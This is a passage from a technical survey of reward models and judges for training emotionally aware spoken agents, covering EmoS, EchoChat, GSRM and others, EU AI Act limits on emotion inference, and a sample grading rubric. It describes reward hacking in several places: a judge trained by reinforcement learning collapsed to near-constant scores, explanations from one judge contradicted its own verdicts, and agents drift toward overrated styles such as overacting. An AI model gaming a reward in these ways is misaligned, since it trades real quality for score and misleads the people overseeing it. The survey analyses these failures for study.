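*EmoS* starts from a theory of emotional intelligence by the psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer, which describes four abilities: perceiving emotions, understanding how they arise and change, using them in thinking, and managing them. *EmoS* turns these into ten tasks. In one task that tests using emotions in thinking, a user says in a sad, heavy voice that they have firmly decided to resign, and the agent should help them think it through instead of putting the date in a calendar.

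The theory determines which situations the framework covers. It doesn't define the grades, which form a separate scale of quality:

| Grade | General meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Incoherent or mechanical, and unusable |
| 2 | Factually correct but detached or blunt |
| 3 | Empathetic, appropriate and helpful |
| 4 | Excellent, for example because it guides the user's emotion well |

Each task has its own version of the scale. In several examples, the replies graded 4 and 3 use the same words and differ only in voice. A mechanical delivery therefore lowers the grade by one, which is a clear, usable rule for how much delivery matters.

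The version of the scale for reading emotion from the voice is harder to defend. A reply that reacts to the wrong emotion gets a 2, and a reply that ignores the emotion gets a 1. In the example, a sobbing job applicant describes opening an employer's feedback, and a reply that congratulates the applicant on an offer gets the 2. An agent trained on this scale would score higher by always guessing an emotion, even if every guess was wrong, than by ignoring emotion. Many designers would want to swap the two grades.

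To make the data, the team had the language model DeepSeek-R1 write each dialogue with four replies, one for each grade, and explain the grades. A commercial speech synthesiser then spoke the lines with a specified emotion, speed and volume. The team discarded recordings in which a speech recogniser got more than 5% of the words or characters wrong, and people checked the rest for naturalness and correct emotion. The resulting dataset, EmoDialogue, contains 72,588 pairs of user speech and replies in Chinese and English, totalling about 383 hours.

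The reward model, also called EmoS, listens to a dialogue, writes out its reasoning and gives a grade. The team built it from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open listening model, using SFT and then GRPO. The main reward for a grade that is $\Delta$ steps from the label is

$$R_a = 2e^{-2\Delta}$$

except that an error of three steps earns nothing. An exact grade earns 2, a grade one step off earns 0.27, and a grade two steps off earns 0.04. The team chose this steep drop to discourage safe, approximate grades. A second language model also scores the reasoning, and that score counts in full only if the grade is right.

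The table shows how often each judge gave exactly the labelled grade.

| Judge | Synthetic test dialogues | Real speech from YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Random grades | 26.4% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B before training | 37.2% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 52.6% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 43.3% |
| EmoS | 83.8% | 62.9% |
| Six graduate students (average) | 86.0% | not reported |

The test in the first column favors EmoS. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the replies on request for both training and testing, so EmoS may partly have learned how DeepSeek-R1 writes a grade-2 reply. The team acknowledges that the similarity between the training and test replies may have helped. The YouTube result is a better guide, and EmoS still leads there by almost 20 points. But the team kept only the YouTube samples on which at least three of four experts agreed, so the most debatable cases are missing.

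This kind of accuracy also doesn't show whether EmoS would make a good reward. GRPO needs agreement within each prompt, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues report only exact matches. The test replies to each prompt differ by whole grades, while a trained agent might produce four replies that all deserve a 3. The team lists training an agent as future work.

### When the target depends on a guess

In *EchoChat*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to work out the user's state before it speaks. The agent writes down what it hears in the voice, what the user probably feels and needs, and what kind of support to offer. It then picks one of three speaking styles for its reply: comforting, calm or excited. For example, it uses an excited voice with a happy user planning a party, and a comforting one with a user complaining sarcastically about a neighbour's building work.

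A language model scores the three stages of reasoning. With the scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reasoning reward is

$$R_{\text{reasoning}} = \alpha_1 s_1 + \alpha_2 s_2 g_1 + \alpha_3 s_3 g_1 g_2$$

Here $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the scores for perception, the user's mental state and the support strategy, and the weights $\alpha$ add up to 1. The gate $g_1$ is 1 if the perception score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, and $g_2$ does the same for the mental-state score. The total reward is

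$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{reasoning}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{response}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}}$$

The response part combines a content score with a yes-or-no score for whether the voice suits the user's emotion. The format part checks that the output has the required structure.

Suppose a user says "They've moved me to the Berlin office" close to tears, and the agent mistakes the emotion for excitement. It reasons consistently from that mistake, infers that the user wants to celebrate, and offers bubbly congratulations. If the perception score is 0.2 and the other two are 1, with equal weights and a threshold of 0.6, the reasoning would add 0.37 to the total reward without the gates. With them, it adds 0.03, because the other two scores don't count when the perception score is below the threshold.

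No gate applies to the response score. The paper's main text gives the response judge the inferred emotional state, while its appendix gives the judge the emotion label of the user's speech. With the label "sad", the judge might give the congratulations 0.2 for content and 0 for voice, making the total reward about 0.17 if the two count equally. If the judge accepted the agent's guess, it could give full marks for both, and the total would be 0.53. The judge also receives the user's audio, so it might detect the mistake. Even so, a designer should give this judge the best available label rather than the agent's guess.

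This matters more in EchoChat because it calculates a separate advantage for each stage of reasoning and for the reply. The penalty for misreading the emotion lowers the probability of the tokens that contain the misreading but not of the reply's tokens, so only the response judge's score can make the bubbly congratulations less likely.

Wang, Liu and colleagues report that their method cut the share of errors that carry over between stages from 0.41 to 0.21. The reasoning reward improved the replies much less. Training with only the response and format rewards gave a response score of 9.23 out of 10, and the full method gave 9.26. Training with only the reasoning and format rewards gave 8.40, slightly worse than the 8.64 before reinforcement learning. EchoChat is therefore good evidence that a reward can improve an agent's account of the user's feelings, but weak evidence that a better account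 leads to a better reply.

### How reliably a model can hear emotion

After supervised fine-tuning, EchoChat named the user's emotion correctly 65% of the time. An extra training term that made it attend more to the audio raised this to 77%.

General listening models did poorly on the *EmoS* task where the words are neutral and only the voice conveys emotion. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 48.8% of the replies correctly and GPT-4o-Audio 40.0%, compared with 29.0% for random grades and 86.0% for the students. EmoS's own score fell from 90.8% on synthetic speech to 62.5% on YouTube speech. These scores depend on grading the reply as well as hearing the emotion, and newer models may do better.

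A deeper limit is that the labels in such tests record only what an actor or synthesiser was supposed to express, or what listeners thought they heard. *EchoChat*'s benchmark, for instance, uses 20 professional actors and keeps a recording only if three reviewers agree that it conveys the intended emotion. A model could score 100% on it and still be wrong about what an ordinary caller feels, for example by labelling someone as angry who habitually speaks loudly.

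A good target should therefore make sense even when the guess about the customer's mood is wrong. For example, a calm, brisk voice suits an angry customer and does no harm to a cheerful one.

### Age, gender, culture and users who want no sympathy

Simpler words and more care about content seem right for a child, but when few users are children, many of the voices that sound like a child's may belong to adults. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 users are children, and a detector identifies 90% of them but also mistakes 5% of adults for children. It will flag 18 children and 49 adults, so nearly three-quarters of the people it flags will be adults. The designer should therefore reward only adaptations that an adult wouldn't mind, such as plain wording, and leave out those that an adult would, such as a sing-song voice. For anything that depends on age, the agent can ask how old the user is.

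Adapting to a speaker's gender is more awkward because the adaptation itself may be a stereotype. Suppose raters slightly prefer an agent that comforts women and gives men instructions. A judge trained on their ratings will learn that preference, and GRPO can magnify even a small difference in score. *EchoChat* lists the speaker's apparent gender among the things the agent should perceive, and the reasoning in its published examples sometimes refers to the user as "she". The paper doesn't test whether perceiving gender changes the replies. A designer can test the judge for gender bias by converting a user's recording to a voice of another gender, keeping the words and expression, and scoring the same reply to both versions. The scores should be equal unless gender matters to the question.

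Cultural differences are easy to miss when everyone is held to one standard. The Chinese half of EmoDialogue used instructions translated from English, including the descriptions of each grade. EmoS matched the labels more often in Chinese (86.9%) than in English (80.6%), but that can't show whether Chinese and English speakers want the same kind of reply. To find out, the designer would need raters from each community to judge replies without a shared answer key. If one group finds a reply warm and another finds it overfamiliar, a single average score will not suit either group.

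Some users want no emotional response. On the general *EmoS* scale, a correct but detached reply gets a 2, even though it may be what someone checking a train time wants. The top replies also tend to remark on the user's voice. The best answer to the sobbing applicant mentions the sobbing, which some people would find kind and others intrusive. The training prompts should include cases where a plain answer gets the top grade, and an explicit request such as "just give me the number" should override anything the agent detects in the user's voice.

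### Where EU law restricts emotion inference

The EU's AI Act applies special rules to systems for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, including voice data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that these rules don't cover detecting a raised voice or a whisper unless the system uses it to infer emotion. They also don't cover detecting physical states such as pain and fatigue.

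| Use | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotion from voice in workplaces and education | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | February 2025 |
| Inferring emotion from voice elsewhere | The organisation using the system must tell the people exposed to it | 2 August 2026 |
| Inferring emotion from voice elsewhere | High-risk, with duties such as risk management and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
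| Inferring emotion from written text | Outside the ban and the definition above | |

The last high-risk date is 16 months later than originally planned, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The deadline for the duty to inform people didn't change, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

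The European Commission's *Biometrics* guidance classes a system that infers call-centre customers' anger from tone, pitch and volume as high-risk, so it is legal under conditions. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists tracking call-centre employees' emotions by voice among its examples of banned uses. The Commission's guidance doesn't treat sorting people by age or gender as high-risk, though its examples use faces and keystrokes. The duty to inform people also covers systems that sort them by biometric data.

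It is less clear how the ban applies to an assistant that reacts to tone only as a side effect of conversation. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the legal status of such secondary functions unsettled. An agent like EchoChat, which writes down the user's emotion, seems easier to classify as emotion recognition than one that never names it. Based on the wording of the definition, these rules shouldn't apply to a judge that receives only the agent's synthetic voice, because it isn't inferring a person's emotion.

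### A specification for a billing complaint

**Situation.** A customer calls about being charged €48 twice for March. The customer speaks quickly and loudly and says they have called before. The account record shows both charges and the earlier call. The agent can issue a refund, which takes up to five working days.

The agent should sound serious, steady and fairly brisk with every customer who reports a duplicate charge, however the customer sounds, so it doesn't need to infer anger from the voice.

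**Rating.** Two raters listen separately and mark each item as a pass or a fail. Software measures the pace.

| Item | The reply passes if |
|---|---|
| Error | The first two sentences identify the duplicate March charge |
| Apology | It apologises exactly once and mentions the earlier call |
| Remedy | It gives the amount of the refund and the five-day limit |
| Truth | It matches the account record and claims no action the agent hasn't taken |
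| Respect | It doesn't blame the customer, name their emotion or tell them to calm down |
| Pace | It runs at 140 to 170 words per minute |
| Tone | It sounds closer to a "serious and steady" sample recording than to cheerful, bored or agitated ones |

A reply gets a grade of 1 if it fails on truth or respect. Otherwise it gets a 4 if every item passes, a 3 if one fails and a 2 if more than one fails. If the customer has asked the agent to skip the sympathy, the apology item passes only if the reply doesn't apologize.

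This reply gets a 4: "I can see two €48 charges for March, and one of them is our mistake. I'm sorry you had to call twice about it. I've just issued a €48 refund, and it should reach you within five working days." The same words in a cheerful voice get a 3. If the agent hasn't issued the refund, the reply gets a 1, however kind the voice is.

Before the designer uses the grades as a reward, the raters mark 50 varied replies as a check. If they disagree on an item more than five times, the designer rewrites it or replaces its sample recordings. The pace limits are starting values for English, and the designer should adjust them to the agent's normal voice.

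## Choosing what produces the score

Two raters can grade 50 replies against a specification in an afternoon, but training an agent can take tens of thousands of grades, so the designer needs a cheaper source for most of them. The options differ greatly in price, and the cheap ones are often good enough for part of the grading.

### Error rates from a speech recogniser

Transcription rewards start from an error rate. Counted in words, it is

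$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of wrong, missing and extra words in the transcript, and $N$ is the number of words in the intended text. If the agent means to say "I've just issued a €48 refund" and the recogniser writes "€40", one word in six is wrong and the rate is 17%. The character error rate works the same way, letter by letter.

Both rates reflect mumbling and skipped, repeated or invented words. They don't measure emotion or style, as the Korean synthesiser's flattened speech showed. They also don't measure whether the reply is true, because the speech is checked against the agent's own text.

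In Chinese, many characters share a sound and some have several pronunciations, so matching characters is a poor test of pronunciation. *SwanVoice* (2026), which describes a speech synthesiser, instead uses a recogniser that transcribes sounds and tones.

Recognisers also transcribe some ways of speaking more accurately than others. In *SageLM*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o compare transcripts of answers from two spoken agents. One agent's pace and prosody caused many transcription errors, which biased GPT-4o towards the other agent. A reward with this bias would train an agent to speak in whatever way the recogniser transcribes most accurately.

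The error rate also becomes less useful as the agent improves. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) describes a synthesiser whose error-rate reward fluctuated late in training and became less informative about further progress. Once the recogniser transcribes nearly every sample correctly, the remaining differences may be mostly noise. GRPO's usual scaling divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies that noise. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, so a tiny gap in one group stays small as long as other groups vary more.

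The error rate works best as a minimum standard. For example, the designer could give full marks to any reply with an error rate below 3% and use another score to rank those replies. It also helps to leave out prompts that the reward can't grade. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* excludes dialects and style instructions from the first phase of reinforcement learning for this reason.

### Predicted listening quality

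UTMOS is a small model that predicts the average quality score listeners would give a recording, usually from 1 to 5. It works without a transcript or a reference recording and is useful for catching noise, distortion and obviously robotic speech.

UTMOS does badly on conversation. Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026), in *GSRM*, asked people to rate how human two sets of dialogues sounded. Scores from UTMOSv2, the current version, correlated with the ratings at −0.19 for 1,000 synthetic dialogues and 0.20 for 490 dialogues with a full-duplex agent. Among the synthetic dialogues, those with higher predicted quality tended to sound slightly less human. Perhaps the predictor gives lower scores to speech with the hesitations and breaths of ordinary conversation, though the paper doesn't test this. A designer can use UTMOS to reject broken audio, but shouldn't reward the agent for every extra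 tenth of a point.

### Emotion classifiers and emotion similarity

An emotion classifier estimates the probability that a recording sounds happy, sad, angry and so on. The reward is the probability of the emotion the designer wants, so someone has to supply the right emotion for each reply. The classifier doesn't measure whether that emotion suits the situation.

It also gives the agent a reason to overact. An apology scored as 99% sad earns a higher reward than one scored as 80% sad, although a customer with a billing problem would probably prefer the second. *HPRO* warns that training for more intense emotion often disrupts the sounds that make up the words.

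The other common method compares the reply with a reference recording. It uses cosine similarity, as the speaker-similarity reward does, but the lists of numbers, or embeddings, come from an emotion encoder, usually emotion2vec. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The False Resonance*, found that randomly chosen pairs of recordings nearly all scored between 0.92 and 0.98. To spread the scores out, they subtracted the average embedding $\mu$ first:

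$$\text{sim}(x_i, x_j) = \frac{(e_i-\mu)\cdot(e_j-\mu)}{\lVert e_i-\mu\rVert\,\lVert e_j-\mu\rVert}$$

They then gave this measure a reference recording and two candidates, only one of which had the same emotion as the reference. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On a set of acted English sentences, emotion2vec was right 63% of the time when all three recordings had the same speaker and words. When only the wrong candidate shared the reference's words, it was right 3% of the time. Later versions of emotion2vec made fewer of these errors, but they matched people's choices between synthetic recordings only 52% to 65% of the time.

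The wording is less of a problem if every candidate says the same thing, as in the DPO pairs that Arora and colleagues built. They generated ten spoken versions of each reply and used emotion2vec to compare them with the human reply at that point in a real telephone call. The method needs a recording of a human reply, so it works with collected conversations but not with new prompts.

*Toward Human-Aligned Judgement of Speech Emotion Similarity* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, describes a better measure of similarity, trained on 2,974 comparisons that were each rated by five people. It matched most listeners' choice of recording in 75% of 635 test comparisons, versus 66% for emotion2vec. Comparing a classifier's emotion probabilities gave 60%, but comparing embeddings from inside the same classifier gave 71%, so reducing a voice to a few emotion labels evidently discards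 differences that people notice. The group plans to try its measure as a reward but hasn't yet.

### A general listening model with a rubric

A general listening model can grade a conversation against a rubric. This requires no training data, and the rubric can cover anything the designer can describe, including whether the reply suits the user's tone. However, the model may base its grade on something other than the rubric.

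Shen and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro five rated examples and asked it to grade the same two sets of dialogues. Its grades correlated with people's ratings at −0.05 and 0.14. With written descriptions of pitch, loudness and timing instead of audio, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.19. This suggests that the model had more trouble picking up the relevant sounds than reasoning about them.

Newer models may be better judges, but they are still unreliable. In the emotion-similarity test, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched listeners' judgments 61% of the time. Qwen3-Omni, an open model, rated the two recordings equally close in 95% of the comparisons, so using it as the judge would give GRPO almost nothing to learn from.

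*SpeechCritic* (2026) cites an audit that found speech judges can rely too heavily on loudness, rich content and emotional delivery, and that their written explanations seldom reveal this. An agent trained on such a judge might become loud, wordy and theatrical, and the explanations might still describe it as empathetic.

How the designer poses the question also affects how well a judge does. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* tested judges on two recordings of the same words spoken in different tones. Some judges could match two replies to the two recordings, but did much worse when they heard one recording and had to pick the better reply, which is how designers normally use a judge. People also found this hard when the user spoke only once. Seven students chose the labelled reply between 54% and 72% of the time, so some of a judge's apparent mistakes on these items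 may be reasonable disagreements with the label. In longer conversations, where listeners had to notice when the user became frustrated, four students scored between 88% and 94%.

Published agreement figures can look much better than this because they often measure agreement about whole systems. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) used 416 pairs of responses to compare an automatic judge's ranking of systems with a ranking based on people's choices. The rank correlation was 0.90 in Chinese and 1.00 in English. A judge's mistakes about single answers can cancel out in a ranking, but GRPO trains on the scores for single answers.

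### Reward models trained on speech

Training a listening model on graded speech can make it a better judge. EmoS is one example, and other teams have built reward models for tone (ParaS2S), for answers to rubrics (Step-Audio-R1.5) and for turn-taking. Four more, WavReward, SDiaReward, SageLM and GSRM, are all versions of the open model Qwen2.5-Omni, and they show how much depends on the training data.

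*WavReward* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trains its judge on 30,000 short synthetic dialogues. GPT-4 wrote three kinds of reply to each user. A reply with suitable words and a suitable speaking style got a 5, suitable words in a deliberately wrong style got a 3, and wrong words got a 1. The styles cover nine attributes, including emotion, accent, age and volume. Speech synthesisers spoke the lines, and five experts checked and adjusted the results. The judge learns from these grades to spot a plainly wrong voice, but it learns little about the difference between an adequate voice and an excellent one.

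Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDiaReward*, used about 11,000 pairs of dialogues, or 200 hours of speech, and separated two qualities:

- In the voice pairs, the preferred version is a recording of people talking, mostly from YouTube, and the rejected version is a synthesiser speaking the same words.
- In the style pairs, a synthesiser speaks both versions. The rejected version sounds like written prose, and the preferred one has the fillers and sentence fragments of spontaneous talk.

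An instruction tells SDiaReward which quality to score. It writes no reasoning. It averages its internal features over the dialogue, and a small output module turns the average into a score. Training minimises

$$L = -\log\sigma(r^+ - r^-) + \lambda\,(r^+ + r^-)^2$$

where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected versions. The first term is the usual preference loss, which depends only on the gap between the scores. The second keeps each pair centred near zero. Without it, the average score of preferred dialogues drifted to about 5; with it, the average was 0.3. GRPO would ignore a constant shift like this, but a designer who wanted a fixed pass mark could not.

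Most of SageLM's training data compares the content of replies. Ge and colleagues took text answers that GPT-4 had already graded and converted them to speech with seven synthesisers, which gave about 317,000 comparisons. Only 4,270 training comparisons concern the voice, specifically whether a reply has the right emotion, gender or cartoon character's voice. SageLM picks a winner or declares a tie on each of five aspects, and explains why. Language models wrote the explanations, or rationales, in the training data, and SFT trained SageLM to reproduce them along with the verdicts.

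The team trained SageLM on content first. In a smaller version of the model, this raised accuracy on content from 37% to 71% but lowered accuracy on the voice from 38% to 30%. Adding the voice comparisons then raised accuracy on the voice to 93%. A judge can evidently become less sensitive to the voice during training, much as an agent can become less expressive. SageLM also receives the user's words as text, so it can't judge whether a reply suits the way the user spoke.

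Meta's GSRM rates how natural an agent sounds. Shen and colleagues collected 31,000 expert ratings of overall human-likeness and of aspects such as intonation and pacing. Software measured the pitch, loudness and length of each vowel in the training dialogues. GPT-4o turned these measurements into notes about each sentence, then wrote an argument leading from the notes to the human ratings. The researchers then used SFT to train GSRM to produce the notes, the argument and the ratings from the audio alone.

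GPT-4o already knew the ratings when it wrote the arguments, so they may be rationalisations. But the notes seem to help. Leaving them out of training lowered GSRM's correlation with human ratings by about 0.08, and leaving out the pitch measurements lowered it by more than 0.12.

### Should reinforcement learning train the judge as well?

Shen and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on GSRM, using SFT on 500 examples and then GRPO on the other 4,079. Their first reward was minus the distance between the predicted and human ratings. With this reward, GSRM learned to give nearly every dialogue the same score, and the correlation between its scores and human ratings fell to 0.01.

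This is a form of reward hacking, and a small example shows why it works. Suppose the judge assigns a 45% chance to a dialogue's correct score being 2, a 10% chance to 3 and a 45% chance to 4. A guess of 3 is off by 0.9 points on average, compared with 1.0 for a guess of 2 or 4, even though 3 is the least likely of the three to be correct.

A reward that falls off steeply, like the one for EmoS, removes this advantage:

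$$R = \exp\left(-\frac{(p-g)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted rating, $g$ is the human rating, and $\sigma$ controls the steepness. With $\sigma = 0.5$, guessing 3 in the example earns 0.22 on average, and guessing 2 or 4 earns 0.46. GSRM's scores no longer collapsed with this kind of reward, but their correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.25 before reinforcement learning to 0.27. SFT on all 4,579 examples gave a correlation of 0.47.

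Ge and colleagues got similar results. Their judge trained with GRPO picked the better answer about as often as one trained with SFT on bare verdicts, and a judge trained with SFT on rationales beat both. When they read 100 of the GRPO judge's explanations, 39 contradicted the score that followed. The reward checked only the score and the format, so the explanation did not have to agree with the score.

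*WavReward* seems to show the opposite. Using the same steep curve, Ji and colleagues got 80.8% of grades right on real dialogues with reinforcement learning and only 56.7% with their best SFT version. But their SFT examples contained grades without explanations. Removing the written reasoning from WavReward lowered its accuracy to 59.1%, eliminating most of its advantage on these recordings.

Together, the three experiments support using SFT on good explanations when the designer can get them. If only grades are available, reinforcement learning can still produce a useful judge, as long as the reward doesn't favour safe guesses.

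### What the accuracy figures measure

The headline results of these four judges aren't comparable, because each team counted something different.

| Judge | Result | What the result measures | Has it trained an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavReward | 80.8% | Giving exactly the right grade to 120 real dialogues | No |
| SDiaReward | 96.7% | Preferring human speech to a synthetic copy, or spontaneous wording to written wording | No |
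| SageLM | 82.8% | Agreeing with people about content, with half credit for partial disagreement | No |
| GSRM | 0.47 (correlation) | Giving higher scores to dialogues that people rated as more human | Yes |

SDiaReward's figure is the easiest to misread because it mostly measures how well the judge tells human speech from synthetic speech, whereas a spoken agent's replies are all synthetic. Three people also judged a random sample of 20 pairs and agreed with the labels only 77% of the time, so the judge may rely on cues that listeners miss or don't mind.

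Lu and colleagues argue that SDiaReward does more than detect artefacts. It chose the human recording 91% to 98% of the time with three synthesisers that weren't in its training data, including one on which a deepfake detector got 39%. It also gave higher scores to a synthesiser designed for dialogue than to ones designed for single sentences. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that SDiaReward ranks several replies from one agent as people would.

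On the same voice pairs, SageLM was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. It scored 96% on its own test of emotional speech, but the wrong replies in that test had either a neutral voice or an opposite emotion, such as sadness instead of happiness. Neither result is much evidence of how well it judges subtle differences in warmth. SageLM's 82.8% covers only content, on which it gave exactly the same verdict as people 71% of the time.

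The 120 real dialogues used to test WavReward came from two agents, one chosen because its replies were mostly poor and the other because its replies were mostly good, so a judge could do fairly well by recognising which agent was speaking.

GSRM's figure looks the weakest, but it is the only one that measures agreement with graded human opinions of naturalness. Shen and colleagues split each dialogue's raters into two groups, found a correlation of 0.53 between the groups' averages, and treated that as the upper limit for a judge. The real limit is higher, because the average of all the raters is less noisy than the average of half of them. By the usual formula for test reliability, a perfect judge would reach about

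$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.53}{1 + 0.53}} \approx 0.83$$

So GSRM has more room to improve than the paper suggests. The correlation also compares different dialogues, so it doesn't measure agreement on responses to the same prompt.

Newer judges keep improving. *UniSRM* (2026) criticises rewards that give one unexplained number, and rates several qualities separately. *REAL* (2026) links its judgments to particular moments in the recording. It predicts which synthetic speech people find more lifelike more accurately than both UniSRM and an earlier judge, SpeechJudge. Those links could also help with credit assignment if training used them to penalise only the faulty part of a reply.

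### From a good judge to a better agent

A judge is tested on answers chosen in advance, but during training the agent keeps producing new answers and moves towards any kind the judge overrates. High accuracy on the test therefore doesn't show that the judge is a good reward. Of the four judges, only GSRM has also been tested as a reward during training.

Shen and colleagues used GSRM to train Meta's full-duplex agent with GRPO on 9,200 spoken prompts. The agent gave four answers to each prompt, and GSRM rated each answer on its seven qualities of delivery and on whether the wording was simple and conversational. The reward was the unweighted average of these ratings. The KL coefficient was 0.01.

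Five people then compared the agent's answers before and after training on 50 new prompts.

| Quality | New agent wins | Old agent wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| Pacing | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Intonation | 66% | 16% | 18% |
| Overall naturalness | 82% | 12% | 6% |

This is good evidence that a judge with a modest correlation can still improve an agent, perhaps because many of its errors cancel out over thousands of prompts. The team didn't train a second agent on a simpler reward, so the result doesn't show that GSRM's reasoning was necessary. The team also didn't report whether the agent's answers stayed correct and helpful. The average includes intensity of expression, which can encourage overacting, though the people who compared the answers clearly didn't mind the result.

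Speech synthesis also uses similar rewards. *AuK Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward model trained on 30,000 examples, half of them mismatched, to detect whether a voice follows a style instruction. *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* describes a human-preference model for complex style instructions. Both models supplied the reward for training a synthesiser, whose task is simpler than conversation because the words are fixed.

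GSRM also took a lot of compute to run. Averaging several ratings of the same answer made it more accurate, so the team ran it 20 times per answer, or 80 times per prompt (the paper also mentions eight ratings per answer). Most of the gain in accuracy came from the first four runs, so a designer with less compute could stop there.

### Human ratings

Only human raters can register every quality in the specification, as well as qualities the designer forgot to include. But if five people rated every answer in a single pass through Meta's 9,200 prompts, they would have to give 184,000 ratings. At 20 seconds each, that is about 1,000 hours of listening, and the agent would have to wait for the results before each update.

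People also disagree, as the correlation of 0.53 between the two halves of the rater panel shows. A single rater's score is a noisy reward, so using fewer raters per answer in order to score more answers makes each score noisier.

Human raters' time is better spent on a few hundred preference pairs for DPO, on examples for a reward model, and on checking whichever automatic judge the designer chooses. For GRPO, that check should measure how well the judge agrees with the raters when comparing the agent's own replies to the same prompt.

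| Source of the score | Qualities it registers | Cost per score | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word or character error rate | Clear pronunciation; missing, repeated or invented words | One run of a speech recogniser | Can favour flat, easily recognised speech |
| UTMOS | Noise, distortion and robotic sound | One run of a small model | Near-zero or negative correlation with human ratings of conversation |
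| Emotion classifier | Presence of a chosen emotion | One run of a small model | Rewards overacting and ignores whether the emotion fits |
| Emotion-embedding similarity | Resemblance to a reference recording | Two runs of a small model, or one if the reference is stored | Confuses shared words or speakers with shared emotion |
| General listening model with a rubric | In principle, anything in the rubric | One or more runs of a large model | May grade the words, loudness or drama instead of the requested quality |
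| Reward model trained on speech | The differences present in its training data | One run of a model with about 7 billion parameters; up to 20 for GSRM | May miss finer differences between an agent's own replies |
| Human ratings | Anything listeners notice | Several people's listening time | Too slow for continuous training, and raters disagree |

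## Building a judge of tone and training an agent with it

A judge of tone has to identify how the user and the agent each sound, then decide whether the agent's tone suits the user's. Yang and colleagues built such a judge for *ParaS2S*, the source of the example about the new mall, and trained an agent with it. Their work is unusually complete and covers everything from the design of the test questions to human ratings of the trained agent.

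### Questions that only the voice can settle

A language model wrote sentences that people might say in two contrasting styles, such as "I just bumped into my ex," said with surprise or sadness. The team had a language model check the sentences and discarded any whose wording revealed the speaker's feelings, such as "Wow, that's surprising." They also discarded sentences that were implausible in one of the styles and those that called for the same answer in both, such as a question about who is president.

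Speech synthesisers then spoke each sentence in both styles. Software rejected recordings with the wrong words or emotion, and three people checked the rest. Besides emotion, the test covers sarcasm and the speaker's age and gender. For example, if an adult asks how to buy shares, the agent should explain how, but it should tell a child that a parent may have to open the account. The team also added human speech from IEMOCAP, a set of conversations performed by actors, and MELD, which comes from television shows.

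Each pair needs two scores, because an average can hide what the agent is doing. Here is how four imaginary agents might score with the two neighbours, on the benchmark's scale from 1 to 5:

| Agent | Happy neighbour | Angry neighbour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always offers cheerful congratulations | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Always gives a bland, slightly awkward reply | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Chooses fitting words but speaks neutrally | 4 | 4 | 4 |
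| Chooses fitting words and a fitting voice | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Yang and colleagues found that real agents often behaved like the first agent, scoring 5 on one style and 1 on the other. That agent would have received full marks on a test with only happy recordings. The lower score in each pair is a useful extra measure because it separates the first agent from the second.

GPT-4o's voice mode averaged 3.40 on the full benchmark, and Gemini averaged 3.55. A pipeline that transcribed the user's speech and discarded the tone averaged 3.18, so receiving the audio improved these 2025 models' scores very little.

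### Listening models that infer emotion from the words

Yang and colleagues tried using listening models to score the two recordings together, but found that the models often inferred a speaker's tone from the words. Such a judge might describe "I'm sorry to hear that" as sympathetic even if the agent said it in a bright sales voice.

Other researchers have found the same weakness. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) reports that audio models lean towards "neutral" when the words are neutral, whatever the voice conveys, and also when a recording contains no words.

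*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) tested whether models could detect pain in a voice. With neutral sentences, every model performed at chance, and neither a reference recording of the same speaker nor 20 examples helped. When the speakers put their pain into words, the same models were nearly perfect. Most models answered "no pain" to almost every neutral sentence, but OpenAI's gpt-realtime reported pain in 85% of the recordings that contained none.

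The problem also affects models that compare recordings, a task closer to a judge's job. *ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 5,175 pairs of recordings that differed in style, speaking rate, emphasis, age or gender. The judges scored 32 percentage points below people on average and did especially badly when the right answer was a tie, an error that GRPO would magnify.

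*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) traces how audio models internally suppress the evidence in the voice, using a benchmark of 3,594 items in which words and voice conflict.

### A judge made of separate parts

Yang and colleagues divide the judging among several models. Whisper, a speech recogniser, transcribes both sides. Small recognisers label the user's emotion, sarcasm, age and gender, and AudioReasoner, an audio model, is instructed to describe the agent's tone and ignore the content. A text model then grades the reply from the transcripts, labels and description, using a guideline written by human experts. Text models are good at this last step because all the inputs are text.

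The recognisers could still learn to guess from the words. In ordinary recordings, most people who say "I failed my exam" sound unhappy, so a recogniser can label the sentence correctly without using the voice. The team's remedy, PolyTone, is to train recognisers on the same sentences spoken in many styles. If every sentence appears equally often in every style, then

$$P(\text{style} \mid \text{words}) = P(\text{style})$$

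and the words carry no information about the label. With six equally common styles, a recogniser that ignored the voice would be right only one time in six, so training has to make it use the sound.

Three experts graded several synthesisers' and agents' replies to 200 prompts from each of the four categories. The table shows how closely each version of the judge matched the experts' grades.

| Judge | Correlation with experts |
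|---|---|
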